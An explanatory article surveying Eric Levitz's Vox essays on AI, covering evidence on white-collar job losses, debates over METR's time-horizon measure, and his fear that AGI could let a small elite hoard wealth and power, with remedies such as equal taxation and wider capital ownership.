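# Eric Levitz on the Politics of AI

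## Who is Eric Levitz, and how capable does he think AI is?

Eric Levitz is an American political writer and a senior correspondent at Vox, a US news site known for long explanatory articles. Since November 2025 he has published several essays there on the politics and economics of artificial intelligence (AI). They ask whether AI will displace office workers, who would hold power in a society that no longer needed most people's labor, and whether the Democratic Party could benefit from turning against the AI industry. As a political journalist, Levitz has to decide which experts to believe about the technology itself. That decision shapes his political analysis, because a machine that can do any office job raises very different problems from one that drafts passable emails.

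### Career and politics

Before joining Vox, Levitz wrote for New York magazine about elections, economic policy and the ideas behind them. The *Eric Levitz* page on Longform, a site that recommended magazine journalism, features his August 2020 interview with David Shor, a data analyst who advises Democrats on what voters want. The *Eric Levitz* page on Bunk, a site that collects writing about the American past, lists two of his 2021 articles from Intelligencer, New York magazine's politics section. In one, Levitz asked how the reigning economic ideology had survived the pandemic. In the other, he wrote about right-wing intellectuals who were making excuses for the historical disenfranchisement of Black Americans.

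Levitz was a senior correspondent at Vox by 29 May 2024. According to WNYC's *Eric Levitz* page, he went on the New York public radio station that day to explain why President Biden was polling badly with younger, Black and Latino voters. His beat has stayed broad since then, and he returned to the station in August 2025 to talk about tariffs.

Judging by these pieces, Levitz is left of center, and he often argues with other people who are. In July 2024, while many Democrats were defending Biden's place on the ticket, he wrote that their arguments kept getting worse and that history was no reason for the party to keep its nominee. Similarly, he shares many of progressives' worries about AI but disputes the evidence that some progressives offer.

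### The essays on AI

Four essays carry most of what Levitz has written on the subject. In order of date they are:

- November 2025, *The most likely AI apocalypse*: what would happen to ordinary people if machines made their labor worthless to those who hold power?
- 30 December 2025, *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025): do Americans dislike AI so much that Democrats would profit from opposing it outright?
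- 11 February 2026, *AI could transform the economy by year's end* (2026): has AI become good enough to stand in for skilled workers, and how soon might the economy feel it?
- 5 March 2026, *4 reasons why AI (probably) won't take your job* (2026): what grounds are there for thinking that white-collar workers, the people paid mainly for office or knowledge work, will keep their jobs?

The December essay also circulates under a second headline, *What the public really thinks about AI*. The February essay probably has one too. The March essay links to an article called "AI's threat to white-collar jobs just got more real", a title that closely fits the February essay, though the link doesn't name an author.

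The February and March essays came out less than a month apart and seem to point in opposite directions, but Levitz did not present the second as a change of mind. He wrote in March that he had "sketched out the case for alarm in past essays" and had now gone looking for reasons to be optimistic, partly to add balance to the debate and partly, he joked, to reassure himself that his verbal skills would remain worth more than his biceps. He called the threat of unemployment from AI worth taking seriously, but he objected to the certainty of the people predicting it.

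Levitz is also easy to misquote because he often opens essays in the voice of people he is about to question. The December essay begins with a "widely despised industry" plotting to take Americans' jobs, then attributes this picture to "some Democratic operatives and commentators". In February he wrote that an exponential process was about to shake the world, then added that many people in and around the AI industry believe this. The March essay opens with the forecast that AI will push unemployment to 20 percent by the end of 2027, which is the view he means to test.

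In the opening of Levitz's March essay, AI models read CT scans "with superhuman accuracy". Later, where he is plainly speaking for himself, he claims only that AI reads medical images faster than any human and, for some types of cancer, more accurately. He adds that a radiologist working with AI still makes better diagnoses than the AI alone.

### Large language models and AGI

Most of the systems Levitz has in mind are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that can write, code and answer questions. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm then compares this prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right answer a little more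 probable. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a legal brief or a computer program. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good.

A chatbot uses an LLM to answer one message at a time. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model chooses a step, such as opening a file or running a program, then software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the job is finished or the model gets stuck. The February essay uses the example of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, to argue that a system could substitute for a skilled worker if it can finish a complex project unaided, but not if it only answers questions.

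Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Levitz defines as a machine that can outperform humans at all cognitive tasks, is further off. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A machine could meet OpenAI's definition while remaining worse than people at many things, but it would not meet Levitz's if people were still better at even one kind of mental work. Levitz's definition also leaves out physical work, so an AGI could still be unable to do jobs such as plumbing.

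This makes dates for AGI hard to compare. In February, Levitz quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written that the world was only "a few years" from AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything". Such AI would be close to what Levitz means by AGI, and perhaps beyond it.

### What Levitz thinks AI can do

Levitz, a professional writer, concedes in *The most likely AI apocalypse* that chatbots do much of his job better than he can. This is limited evidence about other people's jobs, because journalism suits LLMs well. Much of its raw material is text, and so is its product.

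He also claims, more generally, that no physical law reserves reasoning or manual skill for human beings. If he is right, machines could fail to ever match people only because they are too difficult or expensive to build, or because of a political decision not to build them. None of this implies a date for such machines, and Levitz declines to say that AGI is two years away. He can leave the date open because his question in that essay, what becomes of people whose labor has lost its value, would be much the same in 2028 or 2045, though the later date would leave more time to prepare an answer.

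For signs that machines are heading that way, Levitz points to coding, law exams and self-driving cars, and he draws on an interview with Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who studies the effects of advanced AI on wages and growth. These examples seem to vary in strength. Coding is probably the strongest, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Law exams are weaker evidence, because a lawyer's work includes finding out what happened and dealing with clients, which no written exam covers, and because a model's training text may have included the questions and answers. Levitz himself noted in the March essay that about a third of the tasks in a well-known test of AI's abilities had publicly available solutions. Self-driving cars are the only example that involves physical work. They show that a machine can perceive and react in a busy, unpredictable place,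 but driving takes far less dexterity than rewiring a house.

By February Levitz was citing different evidence. He reported that SemiAnalysis, a trade publication on the chip industry, had declared an "inflection point" in AI progress, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he hadn't had such a glimpse of the future of knowledge work since the release of ChatGPT. Others were comparing the mood to February 2020, just before the pandemic changed everyone's life. Altman and Amodei sell the product they were describing, and Levitz seems to have recognized this problem, because he stressed that executives and pundits were not the only people who thought something had changed. Investors had just driven down the share prices of software firms because they believed AI would soon make many of them obsolete.

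Falling share prices are better evidence than a chief executive's enthusiasm, since investors lose money when they are wrong. But share prices reflect what traders expect AI to do, and those expectations had been swinging. Levitz pointed out that for much of 2025, analysts and journalists had warned that AI was a bubble about to burst. His own summary was that things could get "really weird by 2027" if AI's capabilities kept improving at an exponential rate.

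The same essay discloses that Vox's owner, Vox Media, has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, and that a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic helps fund Vox's Future Perfect section. Vox says its reporting remains editorially independent. Nothing in the four essays looks like a favor to either company. Levitz has repeated their executives' forecasts, but he also devoted an entire essay to reasons to doubt those forecasts.

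That essay, from March, gives his most concrete list of what AI can do. By late 2024, he writes, generative AI could already automate many coding tasks, produce research reports, write advertising copy, review legal documents and "make terrible music at a near-human level". He calls the capacities of current LLMs astounding and is sure they have grown quickly, but doubts that the growth has been exponential. LLMs can translate a text faster and more cheaply than any human could, and he thinks that for many purposes a publisher forced to choose between an LLM and the world's most gifted linguist would take the LLM.

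Levitz also sees specific limits. He thinks a translator working with an LLM still produces a better text than the LLM does alone, because the translator corrects idioms rendered too literally, adjusts the tone for the intended readers, and catches small errors that could cause confusion or legal trouble. He also thinks LLMs cannot reliably perform every function of most white-collar jobs, and that their prose has "bizarre syntactical tics". That last criticism is in slight tension with his statement in November that chatbots do much of his job better than he does, but the two are compatible if he was thinking more of research and summary than of style. He doesn't see any of these limits as permanent. Near the end of the March essay, he writes that even steady, linear improvement might eventually make knowledge workers far less useful to employers.

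Levitz takes AI seriously, unlike the many writers and politicians on the left whom Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accused in February 2026 of ignoring it out of dislike.

AI has improved a lot since Levitz's November essay, most visibly in programming. In late February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has since left, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and could now get through long tasks, as The New Republic reported. By early March, the research institute METR estimated that the latest version of Claude could, at least half the time, complete coding tasks that would take a skilled person up to 14.5 hours. The March essay cites this figure but disputes METR's methods. Levitz made his remark about chatbots and his own job before nearly all of this, and it now, if anything, understates what AI can do.

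## Does Levitz expect AI to take white-collar jobs?

Levitz thinks AI could soon cause mass white-collar layoffs, but he doubts that it will. His March 2026 essay for Vox gives four reasons for doubt. There is little sign of large job losses so far, workers can stay useful even when AI is better at their main task, customers want people to do some things, and AI may not be improving exponentially. Levitz admits that the first three reasons may matter little if AI's abilities do keep doubling.

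### Few job losses so far

Levitz argues that AI could already do a good deal of office work by late 2024, yet the US unemployment rate stayed near 4 percent. His figure was slightly low, since Quartz (2026) reported the day after his essay came out that the rate for February 2026 was 4.4 percent.

He then looks at the occupations that AI should have hurt most. Job postings for software developers had risen over the past year, and employment in market research had grown since the release of ChatGPT. Customer service employment fell 10 percent between 2023 and 2024 but had held steady since. Levitz also cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 92 percent of chief executives planned to add staff. Executives have reasons to sound confident in surveys, so he looks for evidence of what firms do after adopting AI.

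Levitz cites *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper that studies 12,000 businesses. He describes them as European, though the sample also includes American firms. Firms that adopt AI may already be growing faster than others, so a simple comparison could mistake that growth for an effect of AI. To avoid this, the paper matches European firms with similar American ones and uses the Americans' adoption rates to predict the Europeans'. By this method, AI raised output per worker by 4 percent and firms did not cut staff. Wages at the adopting firms were also higher. These are short-run results, and a study of adopting firms can easily miss jobs lost at competitors that did not adopt AI and lost customers.

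Some people inside the AI industry agree with Levitz about the data. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, who runs Anthropic's economic research, saw no significant impact on the US labor market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

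But the absence of job losses may partly reflect slow adoption. An Anthropic study that Fortune (2026) covered in March found that businesses were using AI for fewer tasks than it could in theory do. The researchers attributed the lag to legal constraints and the need for extra software and human checks on the output, and they expected it to be temporary. If they are right, Levitz's employment figures reflect how fast companies reorganize more than how many workers they will eventually need.

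### Interest rates or AI?

Levitz acknowledges two facts that don't fit his case well. Between November 2022 and January 2026, the core white-collar industries (finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services) cut employment by 1.9 percent, although they normally add jobs outside recessions. Economists at Stanford also found that young workers in occupations exposed to AI, those with many tasks that LLMs could handle, had fallen behind other young workers since ChatGPT appeared.

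In November 2025 Levitz had written that AI did appear to be slowing hiring in exposed fields. By March he thought that both facts probably had more to do with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Stanford gap had not closed in the meantime. The new element was a rival explanation by two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, which Levitz largely adopted. It runs as follows:

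1. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its most aggressive series of interest-rate increases in forty years. Borrowing became more expensive, and companies grew cautious.
2. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. ChatGPT came out only in November.
3. Exposed occupations cluster in sectors that are sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38 percent of the most exposed workers are in information, finance or professional services, against less than 2 percent of the least exposed.
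4. A company under strain often stops hiring before it fires anyone. Employment then falls with a delay, as people leave and nobody replaces them, and newcomers suffer most.
5. By Levitz's account, postings stopped falling when the Federal Reserve stopped raising rates, and they began to recover when it cut them.

A hiring freeze can also make it look as though employers have singled out the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers neither hire nor fire anyone for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The next age group stays the same size because as many workers age into it as out of it.

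AI does not easily explain the early part of this timeline, since even in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses planned to use it within six months. The later part is weaker than Levitz makes it look, because he dates the pause in rate increases to 2024 and the first cut to 2025, when the Federal Reserve last raised rates in July 2023 and first cut them in September 2024. Interest rates affect hiring with a delay, but the match in timing becomes weaker evidence as one allows for a longer delay.

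The Stanford economists had answered the interest-rate explanation a month before Levitz's essay, which doesn't mention their reply. Both sides use a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and two co-authors on who suffers when interest rates rise. The Google economists cite its finding that rate increases hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, used its data on individual occupations and found that the occupations most exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, since the tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 were probably not the ones LLMs are good at. The occupational data are coarse, though, and don't separate young workers from old.

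*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026) makes the interest-rate explanation harder to sustain. It uses the payroll records of millions of US workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (89 against 110, if both groups started at 100). The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025, so it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

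Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young workers had grown 17.9 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates changed the gap only to 17.8 points, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9.1, with a margin of error wide enough that it could be due to chance. Graduates may have been having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting them in particular because LLMs are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

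Levitz is partly right about timing. The February note found that, after accounting for changes at each firm, the decline among exposed young workers became noticeable only in 2024, though such estimates have since proved sensitive to how the data are analyzed. Interest rates seem to be a good explanation of how the hiring slump began but a poor one of why it has lasted for the youngest workers.

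The 1.9 percent fall across the core industries may have several causes. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), private employment elsewhere grew by 4.1 percent over the same period. The core industries would have 2.3 million more workers if they had kept hiring as they did from 2010 to 2019. Axios suggests that companies first cut back in 2023 after overhiring in the previous two years. They then found ways to manage with fewer workers, and since 2025 they have been using AI to manage with even fewer or expecting to do so soon. On this account, the decline began before AI contributed to it, so AI's effect could still grow. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, notes that these office jobs rank highest on measures of exposure to AI.

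### Working alongside AI

Levitz next argues that a worker can keep a job without outperforming a machine. The worker only has to complement it, so that the two together produce better or more valuable work than the machine alone. Levitz's main example is a translator who corrects an LLM's draft.

The number of translators depends on how much translation customers want, not only on how useful each translator is. Suppose 100 translators each handle 10 pages a day, or 1,000 in total. If AI halves the labor needed per page, each can handle 20. If customers still want 1,000 pages, 50 translators are enough. If customers order 1,500 pages because prices fall, there is work for 75. All 100 keep their jobs only if the volume doubles to 2,000, and the occupation grows only if the volume rises above that.

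As AI improves, the volume of translation needed to keep everyone employed rises quickly, quadrupling when AI saves 75 percent of the labor per page and growing tenfold when it saves 90 percent. Most of the profession may therefore disappear even if translators complement AI well at every stage.

So far, demand seems to have kept up. Levitz reports that demand for translation has surged since 2022, and the number of translators has grown in the European Union and stayed roughly level in the United States. He says the number of radiologists has also grown, as AI made medical imaging more efficient and doctors ordered more of it.

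The Stanford data offer some independent support for Levitz's view that complementing AI protects workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task itself from those where it mostly assists a person. Employment of young workers fell in the first kind and was flat or rising in the second. This difference also makes interest rates a less likely explanation for the decline, because there is no obvious reason why expensive borrowing would affect the two kinds differently.

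Levitz also expects some customers to pay for a human even when a machine could do the job. He borrows this argument from the economist Adam Ozimek, who points out that hotels still hire pianists more than a century after the invention of the player piano. About 67,500 Americans still work as travel agents, although anyone can book a trip online. Levitz expects similar demand to persist in parts of sales, medicine, law and entertainment. But an occupation can survive and still shrink to a fraction of its former size. Levitz concedes that few people care who processed their insurance claim or coded their phone's apps, and a lot of white-collar work is similarly out of customers' sight.

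### Is AI progress exponential?

If AI's abilities double at regular intervals, a few calm years in the labor market are weak evidence that the next few will be calm too. Levitz compares this to a virus whose first 64 cases nobody notices. He objects, though, that the evidence for exponential progress comes largely from a single measure, METR's, and that this measure has serious flaws.

METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. METR defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. Claude's time horizon is the 14.5 hours mentioned above, though Claude usually finishes a task of that length much sooner. Over six years, the time horizon of the best models doubled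 about every seven months.

Levitz takes his objections from Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. METR's tasks are simpler than real engineering because they involve no colleagues, few limits on resources and little penalty for a single mistake. On the half of the tasks that METR rated messiest, no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. Levitz also mentions public solutions, which the models may have memorized.

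The measurements of how long humans take are also unreliable. METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that it got only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slowness. Levitz doesn't mention the bonuses METR paid for finishing quickly, though Witkin argues that these were too uncertain to change most people's incentives. In a separate test on METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it worked 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits.

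These objections weaken the absolute numbers more than the trend. If every human time in METR's data were too long by a factor of 5 to 18, and horizons doubled every seven months, models would reach a given horizon roughly 16 to 29 months later than METR's chart shows, but growth would still be exponential. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. Specialists might reduce the times for long tasks much more than for short ones, which would flatten the curve.

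METR had conceded many of the weaknesses before Levitz wrote. In a January post that doesn't name Witkin, one of the measure's creators put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to more than 20 (METR, 2026). The later figure of 14.5 hours falls inside that range, so the apparent tripling between the two models could be partly noise. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen, according to the post, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test new models.

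Its author still defended the trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizable errors in the human times would barely change the doubling rate. Some errors also made the tasks look shorter. For example, METR ignored the hours of people who failed a task. METR seems to be right on this point, at least for self-contained software work. It is much less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary office work.

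The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), avoids most of Witkin's complaints. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's, so nobody has to estimate how long a typical person would take. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent.

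Two scores aren't enough to show whether the growth was exponential. They are equally consistent with a doubling about every three months and a steady gain of 3 percentage points a month. The difference hardly matters for freelancers, since either way AI went from almost no projects to two in five within 13 months. Levitz's doubt about exponential progress is therefore less reassuring than it was in March. His argument about complements has held up better, because AI still falls short of the professional on most of these projects and freelance jobs come with clearer instructions than most salaried work.

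### The labor market in late 2026

Levitz set out to test a forecast that unemployment would reach 20 percent by the end of 2027. That outcome looks no closer now than when he wrote. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). This was lower than in February, even though AI had become far more capable in between.

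Layoffs attributed to AI have also been few relative to the workforce. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with some 160 million payroll jobs. The count is rough because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or fail to mention AI when it is the real reason. Goldman also found that data center construction employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest. Those jobs raise the national total but do little for graphic designers or customer service agents, who work in fields where Goldman sees AI reducing employment.

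Neither figure includes people who were never hired. Hiring had stalled by November, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the Stanford research, and his colleagues attribute the gap among young workers to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees weak entry-level hiring as part of a job market in which companies hire and fire little. Brynjolfsson was less sure of the cause than of the pattern. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," he told Fortune (2026) in June.

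### What Levitz concedes

Levitz concedes that office workers could do badly even if all four of his arguments are right. One danger is lower pay. If anyone who can write plain English can build software, programmers lose the scarcity that let them bargain for high salaries, even if companies need as many of them as before. There was little sign of this by mid-2026. The Stanford economists found that the number of jobs had adjusted but that base pay, which excludes bonuses and stock, hardly had. The Economic Policy Institute, a labor think tank, argues in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that wages have grown slowly because policies weakened workers against their employers, and that technology has had little to do with it. Programmers could still lose out on this view, but stronger bargaining rights would protect them even if AI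 kept improving.

He also concedes that most white-collar workers could usefully complement AI while a large minority could not, and that Americans want only so much tax advice, contract review and personnel auditing. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did there. By the same arithmetic as in the translator example, the other 25 would keep their jobs only if the White House wanted three and a half times as much economic advice, and a president has limited time to read it.

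Many of those 25 would be junior staff who were learning on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divide in the wider economy, where employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and has grown faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If companies stop hiring beginners, it is unclear where the next generation of experienced workers will get that practice.

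## What does Levitz fear if human labor loses its value?

Levitz fears that the few people who controlled AI would gain nearly all the wealth and power, and that everyone else would have no way to make them share it. He explained why in *The most likely AI apocalypse* in November 2025. Four months later, he listed his reasons for thinking that most office workers would keep their jobs. The essays are compatible because in the first he considered what would happen if AGI did eventually arrive.

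### From worthless labor to oligarchy

His argument has five steps:

1. AGI makes most people's labor worthless.
2. Equality advanced in the past partly because elites needed productive and loyal workers.
3. Elites who no longer need workers have less reason to share wealth or power with them.
4. People could still threaten to revolt, but AI surveillance and weapons could weaken that threat.
5. A small group could therefore keep the gains from AI for itself.

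Economists have a standard objection to the first step. Even if AI is better than people at everything, there may not be enough computing power for it to do everything. AI would then be used for the most valuable work, and people would still earn something by doing the rest, but they might not earn enough to live on. If an AI system can do an accountant's work for $10,000 a year, employers have little reason to pay an accountant more than that.

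*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, makes an argument very close to Levitz's. It cites a guess by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. It also cites a model by Donghyun Suh and Anton Korinek, the economist Levitz interviewed. In the model, wages collapse if machines eventually take over every task, but recover after a sharp fall if machines can never do some tasks. Levitz's definition of AGI covers only mental work, so plumbers' labor would keep its value at first, though former accountants might retrain as plumbers and compete with them.

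Some historical evidence supports the claim that elites shared more when they needed people. Drago and Laine draw on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. War and pandemics fit Levitz's account well, because governments that needed millions of soldiers had to offer them something in return, and plagues raised wages by making workers scarce. AGI would do the opposite by making labor abundant.

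But elites' need for workers was only part of the reason, as Levitz says. Drago and Laine also credit the spread of liberal ideas and the growth of wealth, which made it affordable to help the poor. And some people who produce little have done well politically. Retired Americans, for example, vote in large numbers, which is partly why Social Security is the largest federal program. As long as elections decide who governs, politicians will still want the votes of people whose labor is worthless.

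This makes the fourth step important, because an elite that doesn't fear revolt can more safely ignore or abolish elections. Rulers have always needed soldiers who would obey them. When Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. A ruler with an army of machines might never face such a defection. Drago and Laine point out that AI could also make a coup harder, since programmers could code limits on the use of force into the machines. Whether those limits protected the public would depend on who could rewrite them.

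### The resource curse and the intelligence curse

Levitz compares a society with AGI to a country that lives off oil or minerals. Some of these countries have slower growth and more corruption than other countries, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government that depends on taxes gains when its people become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. A government that lives off oil can do without most of these, because it only needs to stay in power and have enough workers to get the oil to a port.

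The intelligence curse is Drago and Laine's name for the same problem with AGI in place of oil. Governments would get their revenue from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and companies would get their profits from machines. Neither would earn a return on educating, employing or looking after ordinary people. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than oil's, because an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

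They also respond to the argument, which Levitz used in March, that some jobs are safe because people prefer a human. Parents might always want a human teacher for their children, but a government with no use for educated workers would have little reason to fund the school. Private customers can pay for a human lawyer or pianist only if they have an income.

Drago and Laine argue that if most people became poor, companies could still sell to each other, to governments and to the very rich. This is their reply to the familiar objection that companies need customers and so cannot let everyone become poor. An economy could keep growing by building data centers, weapons or a colony on Mars while most people produced and bought very little. This seems possible in principle, though companies that now sell groceries or phones to the public would have strong reasons to oppose the change.

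AI may also not produce the concentrated profits that the comparison assumes, because rival companies can build similar AI models in a way they can't copy an oil field. If enough of them compete, the price of AI will fall toward the cost of running it, and much of the gain will go to customers. Owners of land, energy and chips could still make large profits, because those would remain scarce.

### Congo and Norway

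Levitz compares two countries to show how differently societies can handle wealth that doesn't come from their people's work. The Democratic Republic of Congo is one of the five poorest countries in the world, although Drago and Laine put its untapped minerals at more than $24 trillion. About 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway, by contrast, shared its oil wealth widely. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian.

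Congo isn't a very good example of the process Levitz describes. The World Bank attributes the country's poverty to a long history of conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. Minerals have probably made the conflict worse by giving armed groups something to fight over and sell. But Levitz is worried about a secure elite that neglects people it doesn't need, and minerals still in the ground don't enrich any elite.

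Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a cleaner comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

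Eibl and Hertog think rulers in such countries spend on their people according to the threats they see to their own survival. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over. If that is why he was generous, the comparison supports Levitz's fear about surveillance and weapons, since a ruler with an unbeatable army of machines would have had less need to build hospitals.

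Norway's success seems to have had more to do with timing. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden notes that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an effective civil service and little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not.

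Dependence on a resource doesn't determine what happens to a country. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and Congo gets about a third from mining. To tell whether the intelligence curse is taking hold, Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, but that test would barely distinguish Norway from Congo.

This is fairly good news for countries that are already democratic, but it is less clear how good it is for the United States. Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that extreme inequality of wealth and political influence will magnify the harm AI does there. He contrasts the present with the 1950s and 1960s, when American inequality was much lower. If institutions must be in good shape before the windfall arrives, as Norway's were, the United States starts from a worse position.

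Norway is also less reassuring than it looks, because oil never made Norwegians' labor worthless. Most adults still work and pay taxes, so their government has always needed them. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly while it needs its citizens, but no country has yet tested whether a democracy would do so once it no longer needed them.

### Levitz's remedies

Levitz considers four remedies: AI that augments workers, equal taxation of labor and capital, wider ownership of capital before AGI arrives, and more accountable government.

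The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu favor augmentation, which means developing AI that makes people more productive instead of AI that replaces them. A nurse with a good diagnostic tool, for example, could do some of the work that now requires a doctor. Levitz likes the idea but doesn't think it would last by itself. People add something to a machine only while they are better at some part of the job, and AGI, as he defines it, would be better at every mental part. A company that kept people involved would then pay more for worse results, and its competitors could undercut it. To prevent this, every important company and government would have to agree not to build AGI, or not to use it.

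Taxing labor and software at the same rate would make replacing people less attractive. Suppose taxes take 25 percent of what a company spends on a worker but only 5 percent of what it spends on software. A worker who wants $75,000 after tax costs the company $100,000. Software whose supplier wants $94,000 after tax costs about $99,000, so the company chooses the software, even though the worker would accept $19,000 less after tax. If both rates were 15 percent, the worker would cost about $88,000 and the software about $111,000, and the company would keep the worker.

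Once AI can do the job for $10,000, however, no plausible tax rate would save the worker's job. Equal taxation would still be useful then, because a government that relied mainly on taxing wages would lose most of its revenue when wages collapsed.

Wider ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on their labor. Levitz wants this to happen before AGI arrives. Most people buy shares or houses with their wages, so they would have little to buy them with afterward. They would also have less political power to demand a share of the wealth.

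If Norway's fund pays out 3 percent a year, it yields about $9,000 per person. A US fund of the same size per person would need roughly $100 trillion, more than all the companies on the US stock market were worth in 2025. A smaller fund could be enough if AGI made its holdings much more valuable, which is another reason to buy early.

LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* suggests building such a fund without first raising cash, by having AI companies pay tax in shares. If a company handed over new shares equal to 1 percent of its stock every year, the public would own nearly a tenth of it after a decade. The public would then gain automatically if the company took over much of the economy, and could have a say in how the company was run. Shares would also be easier to collect than cash from a valuable company that has yet to make a profit.

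Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* calls this approach "pre-distribution" and contrasts it with taxing AI companies and billionaires to pay for services or a basic income. If Levitz is right about power, the difference matters because a future government could end a basic income by declining to renew it. Taking away shares that people already own is harder politically, though a government that controls the courts and the police could still do it. Because wider ownership depends on the government to enforce it, Levitz's call for more accountable government is essential to the rest of his program.

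### Could the existing welfare state cope?

Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, argues that existing welfare tools are enough to deal with job losses from AI. Governments already support retirees, children, and unemployed or disabled people, so they would not have to invent a way to pay people who don't work.

He seems right that paying for it would be feasible. Suppose workers earn 60 out of every 100 dollars of national income, and AI doubles total income to 200 but cuts wages to 20. Owners of capital then receive 180. An additional tax of 40, or 22 percent of their income, would bring workers back up to 60. The tax rate would have to be higher if wages fell before growth took off. If national income were 110 and wages were 40, owners would have to pay 20 out of their 70, or 29 percent.

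Drago and Laine think this awkward period is likely because the explosive growth needed for a generous basic income may not come until general-purpose robots exist. They also worry that a country that taxed AI heavily would fall behind its rivals, and that rich countries would not extend a basic income to foreigners. A country with no AI industry of its own might have little to tax.

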